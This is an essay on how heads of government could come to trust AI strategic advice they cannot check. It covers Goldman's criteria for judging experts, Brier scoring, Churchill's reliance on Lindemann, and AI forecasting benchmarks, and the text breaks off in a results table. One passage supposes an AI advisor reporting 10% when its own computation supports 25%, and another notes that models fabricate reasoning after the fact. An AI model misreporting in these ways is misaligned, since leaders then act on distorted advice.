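# How leaders could come to trust strategic advice they cannot check

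## What does it take to trust advice that one cannot check?

Heads of government routinely act on advice from generals, economists, scientists and intelligence services that they could not have worked out for themselves. An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a leader forecasts and recommendations on matters of state. Unlike with human advisors, there may be nobody in the government, however expert, who could follow the reasoning behind its advice. Whether anything could justify acting on such advice is partly a philosophical question about when a person may rely on another's word, and partly a question for the statistics of forecasting and for experiments on AI systems.

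Leaders may soon take strategic advice from AI. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that American presidents will consult a dedicated model on strategy, as some company chiefs already do, and finds it easy to imagine a president using it to prepare for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Harding (2026) reports in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* that Blair, the former British prime minister, wants governments to use AI in policy decisions.

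In a hypothetical case, a neighbouring state has massed troops on the border. An AI advisor recommends that the prime minister order a partial mobilisation within 48 hours. It estimates the chance of an invasion at 30% if the government does nothing and 10% if it mobilises in that time. The general staff and the intelligence service have the same files as the advisor. They work through the night and cannot reproduce either estimate, though they find no mistakes.

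Part of the difficulty comes from how developers make such systems. The most likely candidate for the role is a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Most of the information the model can give about armies or history enters the parameters at this stage. Developers then fine-tune it, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Nobody writes down the rules that lead from a border crisis to "10%", so the developers cannot look them up. The training text also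 ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in March has information about a troop movement in June only if someone supplies the report or connects the model to a search tool.

The prime minister can ask for an explanation and will get a fluent one, but it may not help. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that current models can write out plausible-sounding reasoning for an answer that was already fixed. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect military commanders to face the same choice between acting on advice they do not understand and rejecting it.

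To act on the advice, the prime minister has to trust that the advisor knows the subject, that it says what it believes, and that its advice serves the government's aims. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose the advisor has overlooked that the neighbouring army treats any call-up as preparation for an attack, and that mobilising therefore raises the danger. This is a failure of competence, because the advisor pursues the right goal and reports its best estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

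Honesty is harder to define for a machine. A workable definition is that an advisor is honest if the number it reports matches the estimate its own computation supports. If that computation supports an estimate of 25% after mobilisation but the advisor reports 10%, perhaps because graders in training preferred firm advice, the advisor has the skill but the prime minister does not benefit from it.

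Trust also depends on the aims behind the advice. Even if both numbers are accurate and honestly reported, the recommendation could give great weight to territory and very little to the economy or the risk of a wider war. A government with other priorities might have preferred to wait. Marchal and colleagues similarly count competence and honesty among the marks of a trustworthy AI source and treat alignment with people's goals as a further requirement, although the goals they mean are learning and understanding.

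One experiment shows that an honest advisor can still settle a question that its user meant to settle. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (estimating what a policy causes) analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical choices, and again at the final recommendation, a coin flip set which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical choices, where chance would give 50%. The coin flips behind those choices alone were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations. Because both options were defensible each time, the experiment does not show that people accept bad advice.

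### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Philosophers have long discussed the prime minister's problem. In the *Charmides*, Plato asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a doctor from a pretender. The standard modern treatment is *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in which a novice faces two apparent experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to use, and must decide before there is time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a person who lacks the expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He lists five sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, evidence of interests and biases, and the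 experts' past record.

An expert's arguments help a novice less than one would hope. Many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice is equally badly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion. The novice can, however, observe how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are weaker still when they come from a language model, because its training produces fluent text whether or not there is any expertise behind it.

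Agreement looks like stronger evidence, and Goldman's doubt about it has a mathematical form. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that expert X accepts H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Hearing that X accepts H should multiply the novice's odds on H by 80/20, or 4. When a second expert, Y, also accepts H, the odds go up by a further factor:

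P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as good as X and reached the view separately, this factor is again 4, and the two together multiply the odds by 16. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X holds, both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1, so Y adds nothing, and neither would a thousand more disciples. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. A small group of experts who worked independently can therefore outweigh a large group who did not, but a novice often cannot tell which kind of group is giving the advice.

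Third-party appraisal includes ratings and diplomas. Goldman treats it as an indirect form of agreement among experts, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. Diplomas therefore offer no protection if the whole field is mistaken. Testing organisations and perhaps rival developers would appraise an AI advisor, and the prime minister would then have to decide how far to trust those appraisers.

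An outsider can discover an advisor's interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because the experts who corroborate one another then share it. An AI advisor is not paid, but its developer has interests, and training can leave it with biases that nobody chose. A bias towards the leader's own assumptions would be especially hard for the leader to notice. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis.

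That leaves the expert's past record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's old answers, even in a field where they cannot judge new ones, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everybody later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. A person who keeps getting such things right in advance must have some knowledge or method that the rest of us lack, and we can establish this without having it ourselves. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others.

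An expert's track record is not always available. A juror, for example, cannot collect the records of the expert witnesses in a trial. Goldman also observes that success is most convincing on questions with many possible answers, such as which sequence of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon, because people rarely get those right by luck. A question like "Will they invade?" has only two possible answers, so a record on such questions has to be long and needs a scoring rule.

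For most of their history, political experts had no track record of tested predictions. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from them and waiting for the results. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts were barely more accurate than random guessing. He adds that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, which is a good reason to score their predictions and give less weight to their explanations.

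### Forecasts, recommendations and the Brier score

A forecast gives a probability to an event that observers will later see happen or not happen. "There is a 30% chance that troops cross the border this month" is one. The advisor in the example supplied two conditional forecasts, which give a probability to an event on the assumption that the government takes a particular action. A recommendation is advice to take one action rather than another, and it combines conditional forecasts with a judgment of what matters. If an invasion would do harm L, and mobilising has a cost C whether or not an invasion follows, then mobilising is the better choice on average when

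C < (0.30 − 0.10) × L

that is, when it costs less than a fifth of the harm of an invasion. The 0.30 and 0.10 are matters of fact, on which an advisor may know more than anyone in the room. The ratio of C to L depends partly on what the government values, and no amount of forecasting skill settles that part.

The usual measure of forecasting skill, the Brier score, comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. (Brier added the squared differences for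 "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2.) American intelligence agencies adopted the score for geopolitical forecasts in a series of tournaments between 2011 and 2015, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes. Five university groups competed on hundreds of questions, including the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea.

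Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not play. Suppose a forecaster's real estimate is p and the stated probability is q. The score to expect is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% and states 10% should expect 0.25 instead of 0.21. So the rule rewards honesty as well as knowledge, at least for a forecaster who is trying to score well on the question at hand.

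A single average does not separate two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Brier's example covered ten occasions, with rain on three. The scores below show how three imaginary forecasters would have done on those ten occasions, in modern units.

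| Forecaster | Stated chance on the 3 wet occasions | Stated chance on the 7 dry occasions | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the average | 30% | 30% | perfect | none | 0.21 |
| Sorts correctly but timidly | 60% | 40% | poor | perfect | 0.16 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | perfect | perfect | 0 |

The forecaster who always states the average cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. *Metacognition about the past and future* makes the same point about people who judge their own performance. Giving one's average success rate every time is a good strategy for calibration, but it gives no information about the particular case. The timid forecaster separates wet days from dry ones but is poorly calibrated, because rain follows every one of the 60% forecasts and none of the 40% ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. *How to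 measure metacognition* shows that it equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution. Resolution is close to discrimination and measures how far the frequency of the event differs between one stated probability and another. The timid forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 + 0.16 − 0.21 = 0.16.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than an inability to tell cases apart. Anyone who has seen enough of the timid forecaster's record can read "60%" as "almost certain". No similar correction exists for the second fault. If one border crisis in ten ends in invasion, an advisor that answers "10%" in every crisis is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a prime minister judge the current one.

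### The one-off decision

All of this depends on repetition, which the prime minister does not have. Mobilising is a one-off decision, meaning a choice with very high stakes, few or no close precedents and no second attempt. A mechanic can point to fifty repaired cars, and a mathematical proof needs no track record once a computer has checked every line, but the advice to mobilise has neither kind of support.

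The prime minister will not learn much from the outcome either. Suppose she mobilises and no invasion comes. The chance of that was 90% if the advisor was right, and 70% if mobilising made no difference and the risk of invasion stayed at 30%. Someone who began by thinking these two accounts equally likely should now give the advisor's a probability of 56% (0.9 divided by 1.6), up from 50%. Even if the advisor really was right, it would take about 26 comparable mobilisations, at the average rate at which such cases yield evidence, to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in the advisor's favour.

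The prime minister makes this decision only once, and learns the result only after giving the order. Any evidence available within the 48 hours has to come from the advisor's answers to other questions, or from people and systems that can test some part of this answer. Somebody must then argue that what was found in those other answers or partial tests also holds for this answer as a whole.

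## How did war leaders fare when they relied on a single scientific expert?

Winston Churchill had no scientific training, but as Britain's wartime leader he had to make decisions about radar, bombing and the atomic bomb. He relied above all on the advice of one man, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Lindemann was right about some of these matters and badly wrong about others. Many of the papers that he and his rivals wrote survive, and they show what the two sides told the government before it had to choose.

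### A friend who could explain

Churchill and Lindemann met in the early 1920s and stayed close until Lindemann died in 1957. Lindemann was brave. In the First World War he worked out how a pilot could recover from a spin, which until then was nearly always fatal, and learned to fly so that he could test the theory himself. Churchill also valued his ability to explain a scientific matter in a few plain sentences. The novelist C. P. Snow, a scientist by training who worked in Whitehall during the Second World War, knew Lindemann and thought the friendship deep on both sides. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, Snow (1960) said that other associates of Churchill disliked Lindemann and tried to get rid of him, but that Churchill refused.

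Churchill's friendship with Lindemann gave him some evidence about his expert, though friendship is not among Goldman's five sources. After fifteen years, Churchill had good reason to believe that Lindemann spoke his mind and wanted Germany beaten as much as he did. The friendship was much weaker evidence of whether Lindemann was right on a particular question.

In 1939 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, gave Lindemann a small statistical branch. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *LINDEMANN FREDERICK ALEXANDER Vol2* (2024), its duties were updating an album of charts, answering Churchill's statistical questions at short notice, and reading every cabinet paper on economic matters for points he might raise. When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, he kept the branch outside the normal structure of government. Lindemann now saw him almost daily and sent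 him about one note a day. Departments tend to present their own results too favorably, and the branch gave Churchill a way to detect this, though nobody was responsible for checking the branch's own work.

Lindemann's advice also contained judgments about what mattered. In early 1943 he persuaded Churchill to move more than half of the British merchant ships in the Indian Ocean to the Atlantic, to build up British stocks of food and raw materials. The Ministry of War Transport warned that this could wreck the seaborne trade of many countries. Between 1.5 and 4 million people died in the Bengal famine that year, and historians still argue about how far the lack of shipping contributed. Churchill could not work out from charts of British wheat stocks, however accurate, how much weight to give to hunger in India.

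### Radar, beams, photographs and rockets

Lindemann's rival was Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College in London. In 1935 Tizard chaired a government committee on defence against bombers. With the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, he decided to back radar before anyone had done a decisive experiment, because no other defence was in sight and officers would need time to learn to use it. Lindemann joined that July at Churchill's insistence and attacked the committee's priorities. He wanted more effort put into infra-red detection and aerial mines (Snow, 1961, *The Policy clash*). The quarrel grew so bitter that the committee dissolved and re-formed without him. In 1940 the radar stations gave British fighters the warning they needed in the Battle of Britain.

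In June 1940 Tizard was the one who was wrong. R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old intelligence officer and former pupil of Lindemann's, had concluded that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Tizard doubted it. Lindemann also had doubts at first, but Jones persuaded him, and Lindemann took the matter to Churchill. The air force sent up an aircraft to look for the beams, and its crew found them within hours.

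In 1943 Jones and Lindemann disagreed about reports that Germany had a long-range rocket. Lindemann thought the rocket was a hoax to distract attention from some other weapon. He had reasonable grounds, since the early reports described a rocket of 70 to 80 tons, and he believed that only solid fuel could drive one that far. But the Germans were using liquid fuel, and the V-2 weighed about 13 tons. At a meeting on 29 June, Jones argued that the rocket existed. Churchill, who had seen Jones proved right about the beams, sided with him against Lindemann, his old friend.

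Perhaps the best thing Lindemann did for Churchill was to have someone check bomber crews' reports that they had hit their targets in Germany at night. In the summer of 1941 he had a civil servant, D. M. Butt, examine more than 600 photographs that the aircraft had taken in June and July. The official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), gives the results. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The figure was one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and one in fifteen on moonless nights. Many aircraft never claimed an attack, so only about a fifth of all those that set out had come within five miles.

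The air force objected, and one senior officer suggested that squadron commanders had given the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later took over Bomber Command, thought they had given them to the best. Lindemann told Churchill that the figures were striking enough even if they were inaccurate, and Churchill demanded action within days. Webster and Frankland judge that the inquiry did Bomber Command a service second to none, because it made navigation the first problem to solve. Churchill could follow the inquiry without understanding navigation, because anyone could grasp what it meant for a photograph to show open country.

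### The dehousing memorandum

By early 1942 the bombing campaign was in trouble. The navy wanted long-range bombers to hunt submarines, and a senior minister had told Parliament that the policy was under review. On 30 March Lindemann sent Churchill a short note, which historians call the dehousing memorandum, on what bombing could do to Germany by mid-1943.

He began with German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns. On average, he wrote, one ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 homes and put 100 to 200 people out of them. A British bomber would fly about 14 missions in its life and carry 3 tons each time, which makes about 40 tons. Each bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers in the period. Some 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and if half of the bombs fell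 on the built-up parts of those towns, most of these people would lose their homes. The sum is

10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ = 200,000 tons

and at 100 to 200 people per ton that gives 20 to 40 million homeless.

Lindemann's last step was to argue that destroying houses would destroy morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their home more than losing friends or even relatives, and that people in Hull had shown signs of strain when only a tenth of the houses were destroyed. Bombing could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns, he argued, and there seemed "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people."

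Tizard checked the figures in April. The production programme, less the aircraft promised to the war at sea, came to 8,115 bombers. In his experience factories delivered about 85% of what they planned, so he expected 7,000. He also thought that no more than a quarter of the bombs would hit the towns, because Gee, a new radio navigation aid, had a short range and the Germans would soon learn to jam it. Better equipment would not arrive until the spring of 1943. The air force's own planners had also assumed a quarter the previous September.

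These two changes cut the result by 65%. Tizard also objected that if every bomber flew its full 14 missions, all of them would be gone by the end of the period, and the force would be no larger than at the start. Allowing for this, he estimated that at most 50,000 tons of bombs would land on built-up areas. The table applies Lindemann's own rate of 100 to 200 people per ton to each version.

| | Lindemann | With Tizard's first two corrections | Tizard's own total |
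|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons carried to Germany | 400,000 | 280,000 | 200,000 |
| Share on built-up areas | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Tons on built-up areas | 200,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 7–14 million | 5–10 million |

All three versions assume that damage grows in proportion to the bombs dropped. Webster and Frankland point out that it may not. Later bombs often fall on houses that earlier ones have already destroyed.

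Lindemann replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly because the production forecasts had looked better in March, and partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". He added that even on Tizard's figures the effect would be catastrophic. Tizard did not deny that. *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* (Tizard, 1942) argued that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. Tizard told the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, that he had no fundamental quarrel with bombing, but that Britain might lose the war in other ways, above all at sea, if it concentrated on an offensive too small to win. So after discussing the arithmetic, the two men still disagreed about how Germans would react to losing their homes and about what else the bombers could be doing.

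Blackett, who now ran the navy's operational research (the statistical study of military operations), thought that Lindemann's estimate was about six times too high. He and Tizard worked separately, so their agreement was stronger evidence. But the navy wanted the bombers for itself, and a prime minister who knew that had reason to discount Blackett's view. Sinclair (1942), in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but he also had an interest in the outcome, because his ministry had been fighting for months to keep its bombers. He did list the conditions that had to hold, including that half the bombs hit their targets.

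The claim that losing their homes would break people's morale was the least supported part of Lindemann's argument. He took his figures for Hull and Birmingham, including the number of homes per ton of bombs, from unfinished research by the scientists Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal. In late February, Butt (1942), in *Letter, D.M.B. Butt to SZ, 24/2/42*, was still asking Zuckerman to define the figures on casualties, bomb tonnage and housing density he had prepared for Lindemann. A commentary by the air intelligence section A.I.3c (Air Liaison) (1942) dates the finished report to 8 April, nine days after Lindemann's memorandum. The research did not support his claim about morale. Zuckerman and Bernal had found some anxiety in the two towns, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health.

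### Asking a judge

The government's experts disagreed, so it turned to John Singleton, a High Court judge who had already led an inquiry into the strength of the German air force. On 16 April it asked him what results Britain was likely to get from bombing Germany as hard as possible for 6, 12 and 18 months.

Singleton's report of 20 May did not answer the question. He could not tell which of several very different estimates of lost British production was correct, or whether the German raids had seriously hurt British morale, so he had no baseline for judging the future campaign. He wrote that there was every reason to hope for good results, but that bombing should not be expected to win the war by itself. He came closest to a forecast when he doubted whether Germany would stand 12 or 18 months of continuous and growing bombardment if Russia could hold it on land. Russia did hold, but Germany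 kept fighting for almost three years after his report.

The head of the navy promptly quoted the report to support his case for using bombers at sea. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, answered that it proved nothing because it reached no conclusions. Singleton was a capable man with access to both sides, but like Goldman's novice, he could set out what the experts disagreed about and had no way of his own to decide who was right.

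Ten days after he reported, Bomber Command gathered every aircraft it could find, including many from its training units, and sent about a thousand of them to Cologne. They heavily damaged about a third of the city. Webster and Frankland think that successes of this kind did more for the bomber force than any written argument. The raid showed that bombers could wreck a large city in a night, though the force could not yet keep up attacks on that scale. It was still unknown whether the people of a wrecked city would give in.

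Churchill took a position between the experts. Harris told him in June that air power could defeat Germany within months. Churchill did not accept this, but he treated bombing as a way to weaken Germany before an invasion, and in September he ordered an increase from 32 squadrons to 50.

### Snow's parable

Most people who know this story know it from Snow's 1960 Harvard lectures and his book *Science and Government* (1961). In his version, a scientist who had influence with the prime minister gets a calculation wrong, better scientists correct him, and the government ignores them. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reports him as saying that colleagues called Tizard a defeatist and that there was a faint smell of a witch hunt. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* (1994) goes further, blaming the deaths of hundreds of thousands of German civilians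 on an Oxford professor's arithmetic error.

The dates do not fit that claim. In September 1941, the air force's planners drew up a scheme to destroy 43 German towns. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before the memorandum, the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians its main target. The next day, Portal added that crews were to aim at the built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Webster and Frankland conclude that Lindemann added little new, but they think his note was important because it came from a man Churchill trusted and arrived when the bomber force might have lost its aircraft to the navy.

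Snow's account of the numbers is also shaky. In the passage that Wilkie quotes, Lindemann promises to destroy half the houses in every German town of 50,000 people or more, which is not what the memorandum says. Snow also said that a survey after the war had shown the estimate to be ten times too high. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*, traced that figure to a lecture by Blackett and noted that it does not appear in the American bombing survey's report on housing. Lindemann was still far too optimistic. The American survey put the number of Germans made homeless in the whole war at about 7.5 million, a third of the number he had projected for the middle of 1943, and it took a much longer and heavier campaign to do it. His multiplication was correct, but the numbers he put in and the assumption about morale were wrong.

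*Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports Snow's reply that critics who attacked his treatment of the personal quarrel had missed the point. He was worried about any arrangement that gives one scientist that much power. The Spectator (1962) replied that nobody can stop a prime minister from choosing a confidant, but it saw a strong case for a scientific general staff whose collective recommendations would sit alongside the confidant's.

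### Roosevelt and the atomic bomb

Franklin Roosevelt had something closer to that in 1941. His adviser was Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who directed the government's war research. Bush had to say whether an atomic bomb could be built in time to affect the war. He was not a nuclear physicist, and in April he asked the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body, to review the question. A committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported in May. It gave as much attention to radioactive poisons and to power for ships as to a bomb, which it did not expect before 1945. Engineers were then added to the committee, but in its second report, in July, it still did not make a case for a bomb.

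By then a British committee code-named MAUD had become far more confident. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Tizard passed their paper to the physicist G. P. Thomson, whose MAUD committee spent fifteen months testing the idea at several universities. In July 1941 the committee concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

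Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be made and what it would cost, and to come back before building anything. Compton's committee finished its third report on 6 November and agreed that a bomb was feasible.

The two national committees agreed, but they were not fully independent. The Americans wrote their first two reports without the MAUD results and did not recommend an urgent effort to build a bomb in either. Before they wrote the third, Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD committee, flew to the United States and argued the British case to Ernest Lawrence, who sat on Compton's committee. The Americans did calculate for themselves how much uranium a bomb would need and how much damage it would do, but they knew the British answer. Their agreement was therefore some evidence that the British were right, though weaker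 evidence than the same answer from people who had never heard of MAUD.

Roosevelt had in any case given his approval four weeks before the third report existed. Churchill moved just as fast, approving the project on 30 August while a separate panel of scientists was still examining the MAUD report. Lindemann had written to him in late August that the scientists on the project put the odds at ten to one in favour of success within two years. Lindemann himself "would not bet more than two to one against or even money", but he said clearly that Britain must go ahead. The first bomb took almost four years and the resources of the United States, so he was right to be less confident than the scientists. In this case he gave Churchill his own odds as well as their more hopeful ones.

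Neither leader risked much at this stage. Roosevelt had agreed to research, and physicists could test the main claims in a laboratory before he had to pay for factories. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. By contrast, nobody could test on a small scale whether the people of 58 towns would lose heart.

### Access, past success and rival experts

Lindemann's access to Churchill got his arguments read and also affected which objections reached the prime minister. Lindemann sent his memorandum straight to Churchill, who circulated it to the Defence Committee on 9 April. Tizard sent his criticism to Lindemann, who had written the estimate, and to Sinclair, the minister who had praised it. Once Churchill and his friend Lindemann had settled a decision, officials who disagreed had little to gain by fighting it. The Washington Times (2013) quotes Snow's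 book on this attitude: "who are we to say them nay?"

Churchill could challenge the air force's promises without any knowledge of bombing, by comparing its earlier predictions with what had happened. In October 1941 Portal was promising him that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that the air force's prewar picture of the destruction to come had led the government to provide 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties, and that it had never needed more than 6,000. He warned Portal against putting too much confidence in bombing, and especially against "expressing that confidence in terms of arithmetic".

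There is no sign that Churchill tested Lindemann in the same way six months later, and doing so would have been difficult. Lindemann had been right about the beams and the accuracy of night bombing and wrong about radar, but these were questions of physics and measurement. His memorandum depended on how civilians behave under bombing, and his earlier successes were no guide to that. Tizard's record was also mixed, since he had been right about radar and wrong about the beams.

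Rival experts helped Churchill most when someone could check their claims by observation. An aircraft found the beams, and photographs showed how accurate the bombing was, which the bomber crews could not. Rival experts also found the two numbers that inflated the dehousing estimate, which Churchill and his staff would probably have missed. Governments can arrange for such criticism, and some later appointed official devil's advocates to provide it. But Tizard could offer only a different opinion about German morale, and the one relevant study, on Hull and Birmingham, was finished nine days after Lindemann had written to Churchill.

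## How accurate are AI forecasters when their predictions are scored?

Several organisations now score AI systems' predictions, and in 2026 the best systems became roughly as accurate on these questions as the best human forecasters. AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a few months. Churchill, by contrast, had only a handful of remembered successes and failures by which to judge Lindemann, because nobody scored his predictions.

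The scores come from live tests. The organisers write a question with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, for example whether Anthropic, an AI developer, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. Competitors submit a probability before the question closes and cannot change it later. After the deadline, the organisers look up the outcome (here it was yes) and score the forecasts, dropping any question whose wording proved ambiguous. The scored forecasts form each competitor's track record. Because the forecasts are made before the outcome is settled, a model cannot have learned the outcome from its training text.

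Most competitors are programs, usually called bots, that search for news, put the question to one or more language models several times and combine the answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which describes the forecasting platform's tests of AI, estimates that a good bot adds about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

Raw Brier scores cannot rank competitors who answered different questions, because anyone can get a good (low) score on easy ones. Organisers therefore adjust for difficulty, often by comparing each forecast with someone else's on the same question.

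### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round of ForecastBench, the institute's public test, has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where many people bet or forecast on the same event.

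The superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024, and it has no questions in common with the rounds that the latest systems answered. The difficulty adjustment has to bridge that gap. For a market question, the institute subtracts the Brier score that the market price itself earned. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the figures for the 57 market questions from the human round that have been settled. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the adjusted score is

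0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative number means the forecaster did better than the market. An AI system gets an adjusted score the same way on its own questions. The comparison is fair as long as the market was about equally hard to beat on both sets of questions.

The highest-ranked AI system in July, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. Higher values do not prove equal accuracy, since a small human lead could easily produce 0.14. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

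Progress was faster than the institute had projected. In January, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, about a year's worth of AI progress, and estimated that AI systems would match them in November 2026. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on an early leaderboard for those questions, and Cassi's system had become the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The institute gives the result on market questions more weight because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events.

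The human score is also harder to beat than it may appear, because it is based on the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update. An AI system that matches the median is probably more accurate than most of the superforecasters were on their own.

### A human baseline from 2024

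Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a single human effort from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally argue with one another and revise. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes part of the objection. It warns that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

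ForecastBench scores are comparable only if they come from the same day, because the pool of questions changes. On its scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus shows that the score fell because harder questions entered the pool, which lowered everybody's score. In the same analysis, correcting for any bad luck in the humans' mix of questions moved their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

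A test with fresh human forecasters answers Good Judgment better, and Metaculus has run one since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, chosen for their accuracy on Metaculus, answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that time and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions would not affect the selection.

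On a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 50% to something that then happened and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. The last column of the table translates each average score in this way.

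| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | Professionals' lead statistically significant? | Bots' probability for what happened, if professionals gave it 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 45% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no | 46% |
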